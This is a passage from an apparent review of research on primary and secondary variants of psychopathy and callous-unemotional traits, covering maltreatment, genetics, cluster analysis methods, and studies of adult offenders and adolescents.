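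Youths with conduct disorder but few CU traits reported about as much maltreatment as the callous ones, which is harder for the trauma theory to explain. In this study, maltreatment was associated with conduct disorder whether or not the young person was callous.

Parenting was more closely related to callousness. Larger groups answered questions about parenting (155 primary and 86 secondary), and again the variants did not differ. But both callous groups had less parental supervision than other youths with conduct disorder. The primary group's parents were also the least involved, and significantly less involved than the parents of conduct-disordered youths with few CU traits. Poor supervision may be a result of callousness as well as a cause, since teenagers who lie about where they have been are hard to supervise.

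Other studies have also found maltreatment in the primary group. Among 108 incarcerated girls, Deskalo found no significant difference between the variants in abuse or neglect. Humayun and colleagues likewise found no significant difference in harsh parenting among seven-year-old twins. But in Cecil's study, which also sorted callous youths by anxiety, the anxious group had suffered more abuse and neglect.

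Different kinds of maltreatment may lead to different variants. Todorov and colleagues suggest in the 2023 meta-analysis that neglect may blunt a child's emotional development and produce a calm, callous person, while abuse may produce an anxious, callous one. The 2024 results don't support this, because the two groups reported the same amount of emotional neglect.

The age at which a person is maltreated may matter more. The meta-analysis by Todorov and colleagues cites an imaging study in which the amygdala responded weakly to threat in people maltreated before puberty, and too strongly in people maltreated later. If early abuse can blunt a child's responses, some people who seem to have the inherited, primary variant may have become callous through abuse.

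### Studies that begin in early childhood

Prospective studies measure a child's upbringing first and callousness years later, so they don't depend on what adolescents remember. Craig, Goulter and colleagues (2021), in *Developmental Precursors of Primary and Secondary Callous-Unemotional Traits in Youth*, followed 754 children from the American Fast Track project into early adolescence. Those who developed secondary CU traits had been worse at regulating their emotions in childhood, and their parents had shown them less warmth. Those who developed primary CU traits had been better at regulating their emotions but less helpful and kind. Harsh parenting predicted neither variant.

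This supports part of the ESCAPE-AL model, since an easily upset child with a cold parent is close to the model's starting point. It doesn't support the idea that harsh parenting causes callousness. Meehan and colleagues (2017) likewise found no difference in harsh parenting between the variants, although the secondary group had experienced more family adversity and more of their mothers had psychiatric problems. However, Goulter and colleagues studied 1,829 girls and found that those in the secondary group had received harsher punishment at age seven than those in the primary group.

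Fanti and Kimonis also found a lack of warmth. Mothers of three-year-olds with the secondary variant had been less sensitive to them between 6 and 24 months than mothers of ordinary children or of children with conduct problems alone. On present evidence, a lack of warmth predicts the secondary variant more consistently than harsh discipline does. But most of the harsh discipline in these samples was much less severe than what Keith's stepfather did, so the studies provide little evidence about severe violence.

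The adversity may begin before birth or come from outside the home. In a 13-year study, Cecil and colleagues measured methylation, a chemical tagging of DNA that can change how active a gene is. More methylation of the oxytocin receptor gene at birth predicted higher CU traits at 13, but only in children with low levels of anxiety and depression. In children with high levels, family conflict and partner violence during pregnancy were better predictors. They suggested that the mother's stress might have affected the unborn child. Barker and Salekin found that children bullied by their peers became more irritable, which led to both higher CU traits and more anxiety and depression three years later.

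### Limits of memory

Most of the evidence on maltreatment is retrospective. In 25 of the 29 studies in the meta-analysis, the young people reported what had happened to them. A review by Baldwin and colleagues compared such reports with observations made during childhood. It found that 52 per cent of people with recorded maltreatment did not report it later, and 56 per cent of those who did report maltreatment had no record of it. The two methods clearly identify different people, but an absent record doesn't prove that a report is false, because much abuse never comes to anyone's attention.

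If these errors were random, they would mostly weaken the correlation, and the true association would be stronger than 0.19. But errors that depend on temperament could create a false difference between the variants. An anxious man may dwell on every beating, while a calm man with the same childhood may call it ordinary. The evidence that Ross had an untroubled childhood comes partly from Ross himself. The bias could also run the other way, because someone who dissociates, as Porter supposed, might have trouble recalling the abuse that made him callous and so under-report it.

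Todorov and colleagues checked whether the correlation between maltreatment and CU traits arose because the same person reported both. It was 0.24 in the 18 studies that relied on self-report for both and 0.22 in the 11 that also used other informants, so it is unlikely to come only from the way people fill in questionnaires. This comparison can't show whether anxious and calm people remember maltreatment differently.

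### Genes shared by parent and child

Even perfect records of maltreatment would not prove that it causes callousness. A callous parent is probably more likely to neglect or hurt a child, and also passes on genes that make the child more callous. Maltreatment and callousness would then occur in the same families even if maltreatment had no effect on callousness.

A rough calculation shows how much shared genes could matter. Suppose the heritability of callousness is 0.67 in both generations, as in the 2005 twin study. Parents pass half their genes to a child, so genes alone would make a parent's callousness correlate with the child's at about 0.34. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that a parent's callousness correlates with maltreating the child at 0.3. Maltreatment and the child's callousness would then correlate at 0.34 × 0.3, or about 0.10, even if maltreatment had no effect. That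 is half the correlation in the meta-analysis. If both parents contributed this much, shared genes could produce all of it.

In Keith's case, this explanation could account for his mother's neglect, but it cannot account for the beatings by his stepfather, who is not genetically related to him.

A child's genes can also affect how his parents treat him. If a fearless boy ignores mild punishment, his parents may resort to harsher punishment or give up on him. An irritable boy may provoke them too. The harsh treatment would then result partly from the child's temperament, though it could still make him worse.

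Studies of children raised by unrelated adults avoid some of this confusion. Todorov and colleagues cite an adoption study in which fearless children showed more callous behaviour only if their adoptive mothers gave them little positive parenting. They also report that high-quality foster care reduced the development of CU traits in children who had been severely deprived in institutions. Genes shared with the carers can't easily explain these results. But the studies concern warmth and deprivation, not violence, and the adoption study found the effect in fearless children, who are supposed to be on the primary route.

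Genes and upbringing may also act jointly, which makes twin studies harder to interpret. If several pairs of twin boys had violent fathers, and only the boys with genes for high sensitivity became callous, identical twins would always have the same outcome and fraternal twins would often differ. Researchers using the usual calculation would attribute the callousness to genes, although none of the boys would have become callous in a peaceful home.

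Scott Stoltenberg raises this problem against Mealey in the 1997 commentary. Heritability estimates assume no important interaction of this kind, yet Mealey cited six studies that found one for criminality and three that found one for sociopathy. Stoltenberg concludes that the estimates are uninterpretable. That may be too strong, since genes must still matter for there to be an interaction, but such an interaction does mean that high heritability can't rule out a necessary role for abuse.

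Humayun and colleagues found a strong genetic influence in both groups of callous twins. This therefore counts less against the ESCAPE-AL model than against a purely environmental account of the secondary route. Kimonis accepts the result and suggests that the anxious children inherit their sensitivity. Her model still predicts that the anxious children had worse parenting than the calm ones, but in that study they had not.

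## How cluster analysis separates the variants, and what it found in adult offenders

Humayun and colleagues divided callous twins into two groups by setting a cut-off for anxiety. A cut-off produces two groups even if anxiety rises smoothly from the calmest child to the most worried. With cluster analysis, researchers instead enter several scores for each person and use software to look for groups. If they find a calm group and an anxious group among people with high psychopathy scores, that is better evidence for two variants, though it doesn't prove that they are two kinds of people.

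The British psychologist Ronald Blackburn began this line of work in 1975, when he analysed the scores of patients at a high-security psychiatric hospital on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a broad test of personality and mental disorder. He found two groups of impulsive, poorly socialised offenders, one with little anxiety and the other anxious and more prone to guilt. Henderson found much the same among violent offenders in 1982. But the inventory measured psychopathy only roughly, and later researchers had both the PCL-R and a better way of finding groups.

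### Fitting groups to scores

Most of the later studies use model-based cluster analysis, which treats the scores as a mixture of several bell-shaped distributions, one for each group. With K groups, the density of a set of scores x in the whole sample is

p(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + w_K f_K(x)

Each w is a group's share of the sample, and the shares add up to 1. Each f(x) is the density of those scores within one group, or roughly how common they are there, and follows a normal distribution with its own averages. Many recent papers use a form of this method called latent profile analysis.

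At the start, nobody knows who belongs to which group or what each group's averages are, and calculating either one requires the other. The software therefore starts from a guess and alternates between the two calculations, a procedure called the expectation-maximisation algorithm.

Suppose a researcher has PCL-R and trait anxiety scores for prisoners with PCL-R totals of at least 27, and asks for two groups. After a few rounds, the software has these invented estimates:

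| | Primary group | Secondary group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the prisoners | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| PCL-R average (standard deviation) | 34 (2) | 32 (2) |
| Anxiety average (standard deviation) | 34 (6) | 52 (8) |

Owen, one of the prisoners, has a PCL-R total of 32 and an anxiety score of 43. For each group, the software calculates how common each of these scores is (its density), then multiplies the two densities together and by the group's share of the prisoners. Multiplying the densities is correct only if PCL-R and anxiety scores are unrelated within each group, which many of these models assume.

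| Owen's scores | Primary group | Secondary group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Density of a PCL-R total of 32 | 0.121 | 0.199 |
| Density of an anxiety score of 43 | 0.0216 | 0.0265 |
| Both densities × the group's share | 0.00157 | 0.00211 |
| Probability (line above ÷ 0.00368, the sum) | 0.43 | 0.57 |

Owen has a 57 per cent chance of belonging to the secondary group. His anxiety score alone would have made him slightly more likely to be primary, because that group is larger, but his PCL-R total is more typical of the secondary group. Ross and Keith both have totals of 33, which are equally common in the two groups, so only their anxiety scores distinguish them. Ross's score of 28 gives him a 99 per cent chance of being primary, and Keith's score of 58 gives him a 99.9 per cent chance of being secondary.

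The software then recalculates the averages, and each man counts towards a group in proportion to his probability of belonging to it. If Ross, Owen and Keith were the only prisoners, the primary group's new average anxiety would be

(0.991 × 28 + 0.426 × 43 + 0.001 × 58) ÷ (0.991 + 0.426 + 0.001) = 32.5

The same method would give the secondary group an average of 52.4. The software also updates the PCL-R averages, the standard deviations and the shares, and then recalculates the probabilities. Each round fits the scores at least as well as the last, and the software stops when the improvement becomes negligible. A bad first guess can lead to a poor final result, so analysts usually run the procedure from many starting points.

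### Choosing the number of groups

The software will fit as many groups as the researcher asks for, and more groups always allow a closer fit. Researchers therefore use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises each extra quantity that the software has to estimate:

BIC = p × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

Here n is the number of people, p is the number of estimated quantities, and L is the likelihood, which is higher when the model fits the scores better. The model with the lowest BIC is the best.

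In their Berlin study, Lehmann and colleagues grouped 215 violent offenders by their scores on the four PCL-R facets. Each extra group added five quantities to estimate (four averages and a share), which raised BIC by 5 × ln(215), or 26.9 points, before any improvement in fit was counted. A fifth group improved the fit by 35.1 points, so BIC fell from 3,600.4 to 3,592.1. A sixth improved it by only 26.4, so BIC rose slightly. Five groups had the lowest BIC, but another statistical test suggested that three were enough. Lehmann and colleagues chose four, the number they had expected from earlier research.

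The choice between two and three groups was closer in *Comparing Psychopathy Subgroups Based on Restricted and Unrestricted Offender Samples* (Graupman, Miller and Kosson, 2025). Among 574 jail inmates with PCL-R totals of 27 or more, BIC was 6,438.7 for two groups and 6,436.6 for three. By a standard approximation, that gap gives three groups a probability of 0.74 and two groups 0.25. Two other criteria, which penalise complexity more heavily, favoured two groups. The number of groups a study reports therefore depends partly on judgement, and researchers who expect two variants may find two groups easier to interpret.

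Most researchers then assign each person to their most likely group, so Owen would count as secondary as fully as Keith. Graupman and colleagues avoided this when comparing the groups on other measures by weighting each person by their probability of belonging to each group.

### Studies that began with high scorers

Two studies from the 2000s looked for subgroups among men with high PCL-R scores. *Identifying Psychopathy Subtypes on the Basis of Personality Structure* (Hicks, Markon and colleagues, 2004) analysed 96 American prisoners who had scored at least 30. It used the PCL-R only to select the men, then grouped them by their scores on 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. Two groups fitted the data best. The "emotionally stable" men reacted little to stress and enjoyed being in charge. The "aggressive" men were high in negative emotion, had poor self-control and were not close to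 other people.

To show that such groups are useful, researchers compare them on measures they did not use to form them. Cox, Edens and colleagues (2013) found in *Using the Psychopathic Personality Inventory to identify subtypes of antisocial personality disorder* that the aggressive men reported more fights, were younger at their first arrest, were more anxious and had lower IQs. Some of these results are less independent than they seem. The separate anxiety questionnaire contains much the same questions as a scale of reactions to stress, and we would expect men in a group with high aggression scores to report more fights. The differences in IQ and age at first arrest are more informative, because no scale in the personality questionnaire measures either.

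Skeem, Johansson and colleagues published a similar study of Swedish prisoners in 2007. They started with 367 people convicted of violent crimes and selected the 123 with PCL-R totals of at least 29. They grouped these prisoners by their scores on the four PCL-R facets and a trait anxiety scale, and again found two groups. The anxious group had fewer psychopathic traits. On other measures, its members were more irritable, withdrawn and unassertive. They also showed more signs of major mental illness and of borderline personality disorder, a condition marked by unstable moods and relationships. But they were no more impulsive and no less narcissistic than the calm men, although some theories had predicted both differences.

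Cox and colleagues report an average probability of 87 per cent that each man was in the right group. If the model was correct, about 16 of the 123 were probably in the wrong group. Such errors make two groups look more alike than they are, so the real differences may be somewhat larger.

Hicks, Vaidyanathan and Patrick extended the work to women in 2010. They grouped female prisoners with high PCL-R scores by personality, as in the 2004 study, and found a similar pair of groups. The secondary women had been more violent and had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, more suicide attempts and more traumatic experiences. The primary women had few mental health problems despite long histories of antisocial behaviour.

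The trauma result is probably the best support for the secondary route in these adult studies, because the cluster analysis did not use trauma to form the groups. But the result relies on the women's own memories of trauma.

### Studies of broader samples

Other researchers included offenders with any PCL-R score, or chose them by a different diagnosis. They generally needed more than two groups because their samples also included offenders who were not psychopathic.

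In 2005, Vassileva and colleagues studied 200 men in an American jail. They sorted the men into four groups using the PCL-R, trait anxiety, alcohol and drug problems, and an interviewer-rated scale of behaviour such as interrupting or trying to dominate the conversation. Two of the groups resembled the primary and secondary variants. The anxious group had more severe drug and alcohol problems, but this isn't an independent finding because those problems were used to form the groups.

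Swogger and Kosson repeated this in 2007 with 258 white men from a county jail. Instead of a mixture model, they used a method similar to k-means clustering, which puts each person wholly in the group with the nearest average. They also found four groups, two of which matched the variants, so the earlier result did not depend on one technique. Both psychopathic groups had committed a wider variety of crimes than the other men, and the primary group had the most violent charges. But when Kosson's team later analysed African American inmates, they found enough differences to advise caution in applying such types across ethnic groups.

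In the largest of these studies, *Identifying subtypes among offenders with antisocial personality disorder* (2010), Poythress, Edens and colleagues recruited 1,413 men from prisons and court-ordered drug treatment, and analysed the 691 who had the disorder. Antisocial personality disorder is diagnosed mainly from repeated crime and irresponsibility, so it covers many people who are not psychopathic. In an earlier sample of 80 forensic patients, about half met the criteria for the disorder, but only 12.5 per cent reached the PCL-R cut-off for psychopathy.

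They formed the groups from nine scores:

- the interpersonal, affective and lifestyle facets of the PCL-R, leaving out the antisocial facet because it overlaps with the diagnosis;
- anxiety and the avoidance of physical harm;
- three scales of how strongly people pursue rewards, drive and novelty; and
- childhood abuse and trauma, as the men remembered it.

Among the 679 men who had also completed another questionnaire, 141 were in the primary group and 153 in the secondary. Another 195 had the disorder without marked psychopathic traits. The remaining 190 formed a group that nobody had predicted. They had the interpersonal features of psychopathy, such as glibness, but were unusually keen to avoid danger. Poythress and colleagues called them "fearful psychopaths". They are a problem for any theory that explains all of psychopathy by weak fear alone, although their fear was measured only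 by questionnaire and not by their bodily reactions to a threat.

The secondary group was high in anxiety and remembered more abuse, but anxiety and abuse were among the scores used to form the groups. On measures not used to form them, the secondary men had more emotional problems and were slightly more impulsive, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. After release, the two groups reoffended at similar rates.

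The table compares the six studies.

| Study | Sample and entry threshold | Scores used to form groups | Groups | Secondary compared with primary on other measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hicks and colleagues, 2004 | 96 male prisoners, PCL-R 30 or more | 11 personality scales | 2 | More fights, earlier first arrest, lower IQ |
| Vassileva and colleagues, 2005 | 200 male jail inmates, no threshold | PCL-R, interpersonal behaviour, anxiety, alcohol and drug problems | 4 | Secondary group stood out for non-violent offences, primary for violent ones |
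| Skeem and colleagues, 2007 | 123 of 367 violent prisoners, PCL-R 29 or more | PCL-R facets, anxiety | 2 | More irritable and withdrawn, more mental illness |
| Swogger and Kosson, 2007 | 258 white male jail inmates, no threshold | PCL-R, interpersonal behaviour, anxiety, alcohol and drug problems | 4 | Fewer violent charges |
| Poythress and colleagues, 2010 | 691 men with antisocial personality disorder | Three PCL-R facets, anxiety, harm avoidance, reward-seeking, abuse | 4, including 141 primary and 153 secondary | More emotional problems, slightly more impulsive |
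| Hicks, Vaidyanathan and Patrick, 2010 | Female prisoners with high PCL-R scores | Personality scales | 2 | More trauma, post-traumatic stress and violence |

### Which differences recur

All six studies found a calm psychopathic group and a distressed one. This is unsurprising in the studies that used anxiety as one of the scores for sorting people into groups. Better evidence comes from the difference in mental health, which recurred in Swedish prisoners, American men and American women and extended well beyond anxiety to borderline features and suicide attempts. But people who worry a lot tend to have other emotional problems whether or not they are callous, so comparing two callous groups cannot separate the effects of anxiety from those of a distinct kind of psychopathy.

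The findings conflict on which group is more violent. The distressed prisoners in the Hicks studies fought more or were more violent, but in Swogger and Kosson's jail sample, the calm men had more violent charges. Differences in how the studies measured violence may explain part of this. Someone who loses his temper easily may get into many fights that never reach a court, while a calm robber is charged with serious crimes.

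Cox and colleagues found conflicting results within one paper. They used a single questionnaire, the Psychopathic Personality Inventory, to try to recover the four groups that Poythress and colleagues had found, and then compared the resulting groups. In a new sample of 131 prisoners, 54 per cent of the secondary group committed an aggressive breach of prison rules, compared with about a third of the primary group. But among 61 men from the original sample who had been in drug treatment, 68 per cent of the primary group reoffended within a year, compared with 30 per cent of the secondary group, the opposite of what Cox and colleagues had predicted. Both samples are small, so neither result is strong evidence on its own.

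The questionnaire also did badly at recovering the groups. It put 42 per cent of the men in the same group as the original analysis, when about 25 per cent would match by chance. It matched only 27 per cent of the secondary group and put slightly more of them among the non-psychopathic men. The questionnaire has a scale for low anxiety, so it should have detected a group whose main feature was distress, but it has no questions about childhood abuse. Perhaps the original secondary group was partly made up of men who were neither very anxious nor very psychopathic but remembered a terrible childhood. Researchers who use different measures can label rather different people "secondary".

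### Whether the secondary group is as callous

Most of these studies found that the secondary group was less callous than the primary group, at least by PCL-R ratings, whereas the two-route theory holds that different causes produce much the same callousness. The anxious Swedish offenders had fewer psychopathic traits overall. Swogger and Kosson's secondary group scored lower than the primary group on both the interpersonal and affective dimensions, though higher than the remaining groups. Poythress and colleagues' secondary group had moderate affective scores.

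The gap on Factor 1 can be large. In Vassileva and colleagues' study, the primary group averaged 13.30 out of 16 and the secondary group 10.37. The 1,438 American jail inmates in Graupman and colleagues' full sample averaged about 9.5, so Vassileva's secondary group was less than a point above an ordinary jail population. Keith, with 14 points, would have been much colder than the average man in the secondary group.

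A high entry threshold does not solve this problem entirely. A prisoner could score 32 with no points for lack of remorse, shallow emotion or lack of empathy, by getting all 8 points for the interpersonal facet, all 20 for Factor 2 and all 4 for the two remaining items. Such an extreme profile is unlikely, but a milder version is plausible. The total measures how many features of psychopathy someone has, so two people with the same total can differ a good deal in how callous they are.

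The lower scores may also come from how raters interpret distress. A rater who hears about Keith's sleepless nights and misery may conclude that his emotions are not shallow, and give him a lower score even if he cares no more about his victim than Ross does. In the jail study, raters also agreed less on the affective facet than on any other part of the PCL-R. When two raters scored the same interview, the intraclass correlation for this facet was 0.63 in the full sample and only 0.45 among men with totals of 27 or more. Random disagreement would make a real difference between the groups harder to detect, but a shared tendency to see distressed people as less shallow could create a difference where none exists.

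So the adult studies do not establish that the variants are equally callous. Some highly anxious offenders are probably as callous as any calm one, but the average member of a secondary group is less callous. Experiments that measure how people respond to a victim would show this better than interview ratings.

### Groups formed from the PCL-R alone

Some researchers cluster people only by the four PCL-R facets and look at anxiety afterwards, to avoid building an anxiety difference into the groups. Graupman and colleagues point out that such studies have often found no secondary group, whereas studies that include anxiety or other mental health measures commonly do. The usual evidence for a secondary group therefore depends on the researcher's decision to include anxiety. This doesn't refute the theory, because researchers can't tell Ross from Keith by facet scores alone.

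The minimum score for inclusion also affects the result. In 2015, Mokros and colleagues analysed 1,451 male offenders with totals of at least 27 and found three groups, which they called manipulative, aggressive and sociopathic. The sociopathic men had lower interpersonal and affective scores than the others and reported more negative emotion, so they came closest to the traditional secondary type. The same three groups appeared in another 487 offenders. But when Mokros and colleagues raised the minimum to 30, which left 856 men, the sociopathic group disappeared. This suggests that many of the men who looked secondary had scored close to the original minimum. Hicks and colleagues did find an anxious group among men scoring above 30, but they sorted the men by personality.

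Studies that set no minimum score usually find four groups. One is high on all four facets, one only on the interpersonal and affective facets, one only on the lifestyle and antisocial facets, and one is low on all four. In the Berlin sample, only 15 of the 215 men were in the group that was high on all four, and their average total score was 25.8, well below the American cut-off of 30.

The studies disagree about how anxious the most psychopathic men are. Neumann and colleagues reported in 2016 that offenders who scored high on all four facets were less anxious than the other three groups, as Cleckley would have expected. But Graupman and colleagues found that the 293 men who scored high on every facet were more anxious than both the low-scoring offenders and the 184 "callous-conning" men, who scored high mainly on the interpersonal and affective facets. The callous-conning men were about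 as anxious as the low scorers, so they resemble the primary variant in their coldness but not in having unusually low anxiety.

When Graupman and colleagues limited the analysis to the 574 men with totals of at least 27, they found three groups. The 222 "manipulative" men were the least anxious on average. The 212 "antisocial-lifestyle" men were significantly more anxious and had much lower affective scores, which fits the usual account of the secondary variant. The 140 "explosive" men were on average almost exactly as anxious as the antisocial-lifestyle men, but they had the highest affective scores of the three groups. They also had the highest average number of violent charges, at 7.5, compared with 5.0 for the manipulative men and 3.7 for the antisocial-lifestyle men.

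Keith would probably fit best in the explosive group. Graupman and colleagues regard this group as a variant of primary psychopathy because of its facet scores, but a researcher who sorted the same men by anxiety would call many of them secondary. The study may also undercount men like Keith because, like Poythress and colleagues' study, it excluded anyone taking psychiatric medication, which probably removed some of the most anxious prisoners.

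## The variants in children and adolescents

If callousness has two causes, the evidence for them should be easier to find in adolescents than in adults. A psychologist studying a 35-year-old prisoner's childhood may have only his memory to go on, but with a 14-year-old she can interview the parents and read the social services file.

Researchers also had practical reasons to look for the variants in young people. Kahn, Frick and colleagues (2013), in *Distinguishing Primary and Secondary Variants of Callous-Unemotional Traits Among Adolescents*, cite evidence that CU traits in young people predict adult psychopathy, even after allowing for conduct disorder. When they wrote, American psychiatrists were considering whether to record CU traits as part of that diagnosis. The label could apply to between 10 and 50 per cent of children with conduct disorder, depending on who rated the traits.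 If it covered two conditions, each might need its own treatment.

### How the studies form their groups

Researchers usually select young people with high CU or psychopathy scores, then use cluster analysis to divide them by anxiety. Some also include scores for depression or trauma in the analysis. In *Primary and secondary variants of juvenile psychopathy differ in emotional processing*, Kimonis, Frick and colleagues (2012) selected 165 serious male offenders with high scores on the Youth Psychopathic traits Inventory and divided them into a calm group and an anxious one.

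When a study first selects callous youths, those youths differ more in anxiety than in callousness, so the software is likely to split them by anxiety regardless of what made them callous. A study that finds the variants without this selection is therefore better evidence for them.

Most of the early studies took place in detention, where callous youths are common. Vaughn, Edens and colleagues (2009), in *Investigation of Primary and Secondary Psychopathy in a Statewide Sample*, looked for the variants among incarcerated young people across an American state. The secondary group had more psychological distress, suicidal thoughts and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder than the primary group, and more of them took antidepressants. In 2011, Kimonis and three colleagues reported that, in a sample of detained boys, 92 per cent of the secondary group committed violence in the institution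 over two years, compared with 69.4 per cent of the primary group. Gill and Stickle (2015), in *Affective Differences Between Psychopathy Variants and Genders in Adjudicated Youth*, found both variants among 150 boys and girls who had been through the courts.

### The variants in a mental health clinic

Kahn and colleagues studied 272 patients aged 11 to 18 at a community mental health service in the American Midwest to find out whether the variants also existed outside detention. Ninety per cent were African American, nearly all came from poor families, and only 18 per cent had conduct disorder. The researchers did not select the patients for callousness.

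They formed the groups from four scores. For CU traits, they used the higher of the parent's and child's ratings on each item. The other three scores came from the young people's own reports of anxiety and depression, stressful or traumatic events, and post-traumatic stress symptoms. Three groups fitted the data best, and the table gives their average scores.

| Measure | Primary (85) | Secondary (91) | "Anxious-conduct" (96) |
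| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CU traits (0–12) | 7.7 | 8.2 | 5.8 |
| Anxiety and depression, youth's rating | 51.6 | 60.5 | 59.7 |
| Anxiety and depression, parent's rating | 60.4 | 64.5 | 62.7 |
| Stressful or traumatic events | 5.3 | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Post-traumatic symptoms | 3.7 | 17.3 | 15.7 |
| History of physical abuse | 17% | 31% | 16% |
| History of sexual abuse | 18% | 36% | 16% |
| History of neglect | 17% | 23% | 18% |
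| Physical aggression, youth's rating | 0.90 | 2.07 | 0.98 |
| Physical aggression, parent's rating | 2.22 | 2.90 | 1.71 |

The two callous groups did not differ reliably in CU traits. The secondary youths' self-ratings were slightly higher than the primary youths', but their parents' ratings showed no difference. The two-route theory predicts this similarity. Only some studies of adults have found the anxious (secondary) group less callous.

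The figures for abuse are also better than most because they don't depend on the young person's memory. Kahn and colleagues took them from medical records, social services files and interviews with caregivers. Physical and sexual abuse were each nearly twice as common in the secondary group as in the primary group, while neglect was not reliably more common. But Kahn and colleagues had formed the groups partly from the youths' own reports of trauma, and young people who have experienced other trauma are more likely to have been abused too, so the grouping may explain part of the difference. The pattern was the same when they dropped the abuse questions from the trauma questionnaire, but this removed only the most direct overlap. About two thirds of the secondary group also had no known physical abuse, which means many of them had no history like Keith's.

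It is less certain that the primary group was calm. Primary and secondary patients differed in anxiety by 8.9 points on their own ratings, but by only 4.1 points on their parents' ratings. On the parents' ratings, the primary group was also not reliably calmer than the anxious-conduct group. The gap was bound to shrink somewhat, because Kahn and colleagues had used the youths' ratings to form the groups. But interviewers who had not seen the other results also found the primary youths less believable than the rest. Kahn and colleagues suggest that these youths may underreport their bad behaviour. They may also underreport their worries, in which case some of the youths classed as primary were in fact anxious.

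The CU measure was also imprecise. It had only six items, and they correlated so weakly that the internal consistency of the combined score was 0.51, well below the 0.7 that researchers usually want. The correlation between parents' and children's ratings was 0.15. Some callous patients probably ended up in the low-CU group, and some less callous patients in the high-CU group.

### A sample from schools and detention centres

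Docherty, Boxer and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring Primary and Secondary Variants of Psychopathy in Adolescents in Detention*, combined samples of 419 high-school students and 380 young people in detention, again without selecting for callousness. They averaged ratings of CU traits from the adolescents, their parents and their teachers or detention staff, which avoids relying on one informant. To measure anxiety, they asked the adolescents six questions about the past week. They had expected three groups but found four.

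| Group | Number | In detention | CU traits (0–3) | Anxiety (0–24) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-variant | 196 | 32% | 1.00 | 2.2 |
| Primary | 169 | 51% | 1.20 | 0.3 |
| "Fearful" | 312 | 46% | 1.16 | 6.1 |
| Secondary | 122 | 72% | 1.25 | 14.7 |

The last three groups, which Docherty and colleagues describe as high in CU traits, were high only in comparison with the non-variant group. The average CU score for the whole sample works out at about 1.14, with a standard deviation of about 0.36. The average member of the primary group was a calm teenager with ordinary CU traits, less than a fifth of a standard deviation above that average. The secondary group was about three tenths of a standard deviation above it. Group membership accounted for 6 per cent of the variation in CU traits and 87 per cent of the variation in anxiety. In effect, the software divided the sample into four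 bands of anxiety, which happened to differ a little in callousness.

The fearful group, the largest of the four, does not fit the theory of two variants either. Docherty and colleagues named it after the "fearful psychopaths" whom Poythress and colleagues had found among adult offenders, but those men stood out for glibness and avoiding danger. The adolescents had moderate anxiety scores and slightly raised CU scores, as many teenagers could.

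### Mental health, aggression and empathy

The secondary youths in these studies consistently had more emotional problems. In Docherty and colleagues' sample, they were the most depressed of the four groups, even after adjustment for age, sex and detention. They also scored highest on a short scale of psychoticism, which includes experiences such as thinking that something is wrong with one's mind.

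But the groups ranked in the same order on depression, psychoticism and anxiety, with the secondary group highest, followed by the fearful, non-variant and primary groups. The non-variant adolescents were the least callous, yet they were more depressed than the primary group. Depression therefore rose with anxiety rather than with callousness, so the secondary group's higher depression is weak evidence for a second kind of callousness.

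Aggression is more informative, since worry alone doesn't obviously make people violent. The youths in Kahn and colleagues' anxious-conduct group were about as anxious as the secondary youths and had about as many post-traumatic symptoms, but they were less callous and, by their own and their parents' reports, much less physically aggressive. So anxiety and post-traumatic symptoms alone cannot explain the secondary group's aggression. Callousness may explain it, but the secondary youths had also been through about twice as many stressful or traumatic events, and a child who grows up around violence may learn to use it.

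Gao, Guariguata and Kofler (2025), in *Variants of Callous–Unemotional Traits in Middle Childhood*, studied 340 children aged 8 to 10. They compared both variants with two groups low in CU traits, one anxious and one not. With all four groups, researchers can examine whether callousness and anxiety together have an effect that neither has alone.

Docherty and colleagues also found the secondary group more aggressive and violent than the primary group. The primary group was not reliably more violent than the non-variant group, which is unsurprising if it was hardly more callous than average. The secondary adolescents reported more violence in their neighbourhoods, past and present, and more everyday aggression, such as rumours, pushing and hitting. This exposure could explain some of the violence, as could the trauma in Kahn's sample.

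Youths and parents agreed less about other bad behaviour. In the clinic study, the secondary youths gave themselves higher ratings for impulsivity and cruelty than the primary youths did, but parents saw no difference between the groups in either. Relying on the youths' ratings alone would have made the secondary variant look worse in every respect, partly because its members were more candid.

In *Primary and Secondary Variants of Psychopathic Traits in at-Risk Youth*, Metcalf, Dickerson and colleagues (2020) studied 167 high-risk young people, with an average age of nearly 15, whom nobody had yet identified as antisocial. The secondary group reported more reactive aggression, an angry response to provocation, than the primary group. They also reported more proactive aggression, which people use to get something they want. Theorists had expected proactive aggression to be more common in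 the primary variant, and the secondary variant to show mostly reactive aggression if its problem is poor control of emotion. Keith's theft from his neighbour is the sort of planned act that the secondary group also admitted to.

Most of Metcalf's secondary group had documented histories of maltreatment. The youths' own reports of trauma had helped distinguish the groups, so this finding is partly a check on whether those reports were true.

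In theory, primary psychopaths should understand what other people feel (cognitive empathy) without sharing it (affective empathy). Metcalf and colleagues found close to the opposite. All the groups reported similar affective empathy, while the primary group reported slightly less cognitive empathy than youths with few psychopathic traits. Self-report is a poor way to test the prediction, though, because a boy who has never felt much at the sight of tears has no way of knowing how much other people feel, and may think his own reaction is normal.

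### Studies that did not find both variants

*Psychopathy in detained boys* (2018) reports the most substantial failure to find the two variants. It used questionnaires to group boys in detention by anxiety and three dimensions of psychopathy, in one sample of 847 and another of 749. The boys fell into four classes: control, high-anxiety, moderate-psychopathy and high-psychopathy. The most psychopathic boys did not divide into a calm class and an anxious one. The results were largely the same in the second sample.

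When the researchers added depressed mood, anger, maltreatment and past arrests in further analyses, the split still didn't appear, and the moderate-psychopathy class disappeared instead. This suggests that the secondary variant wasn't missed simply because anxiety was too narrow a measure. The samples were also large and consisted of the kind of boys among whom earlier studies had found the variants.

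The difference may come from the selection step. The analysis here included every boy in detention, and the psychopathic boys probably differed more from the ordinary ones than from each other. Kimonis and colleagues had removed the ordinary boys before their analysis. The setting may also have mattered, because boys who fill in questionnaires for the institution that holds them have reasons to hide both fear and misconduct.

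Although the classes did not distinguish the variants, boys in the high-psychopathy class had a higher risk of later arrest for non-violent offences than boys in the high-anxiety and moderate-psychopathy classes. The classes did not differ in later arrests for violence.

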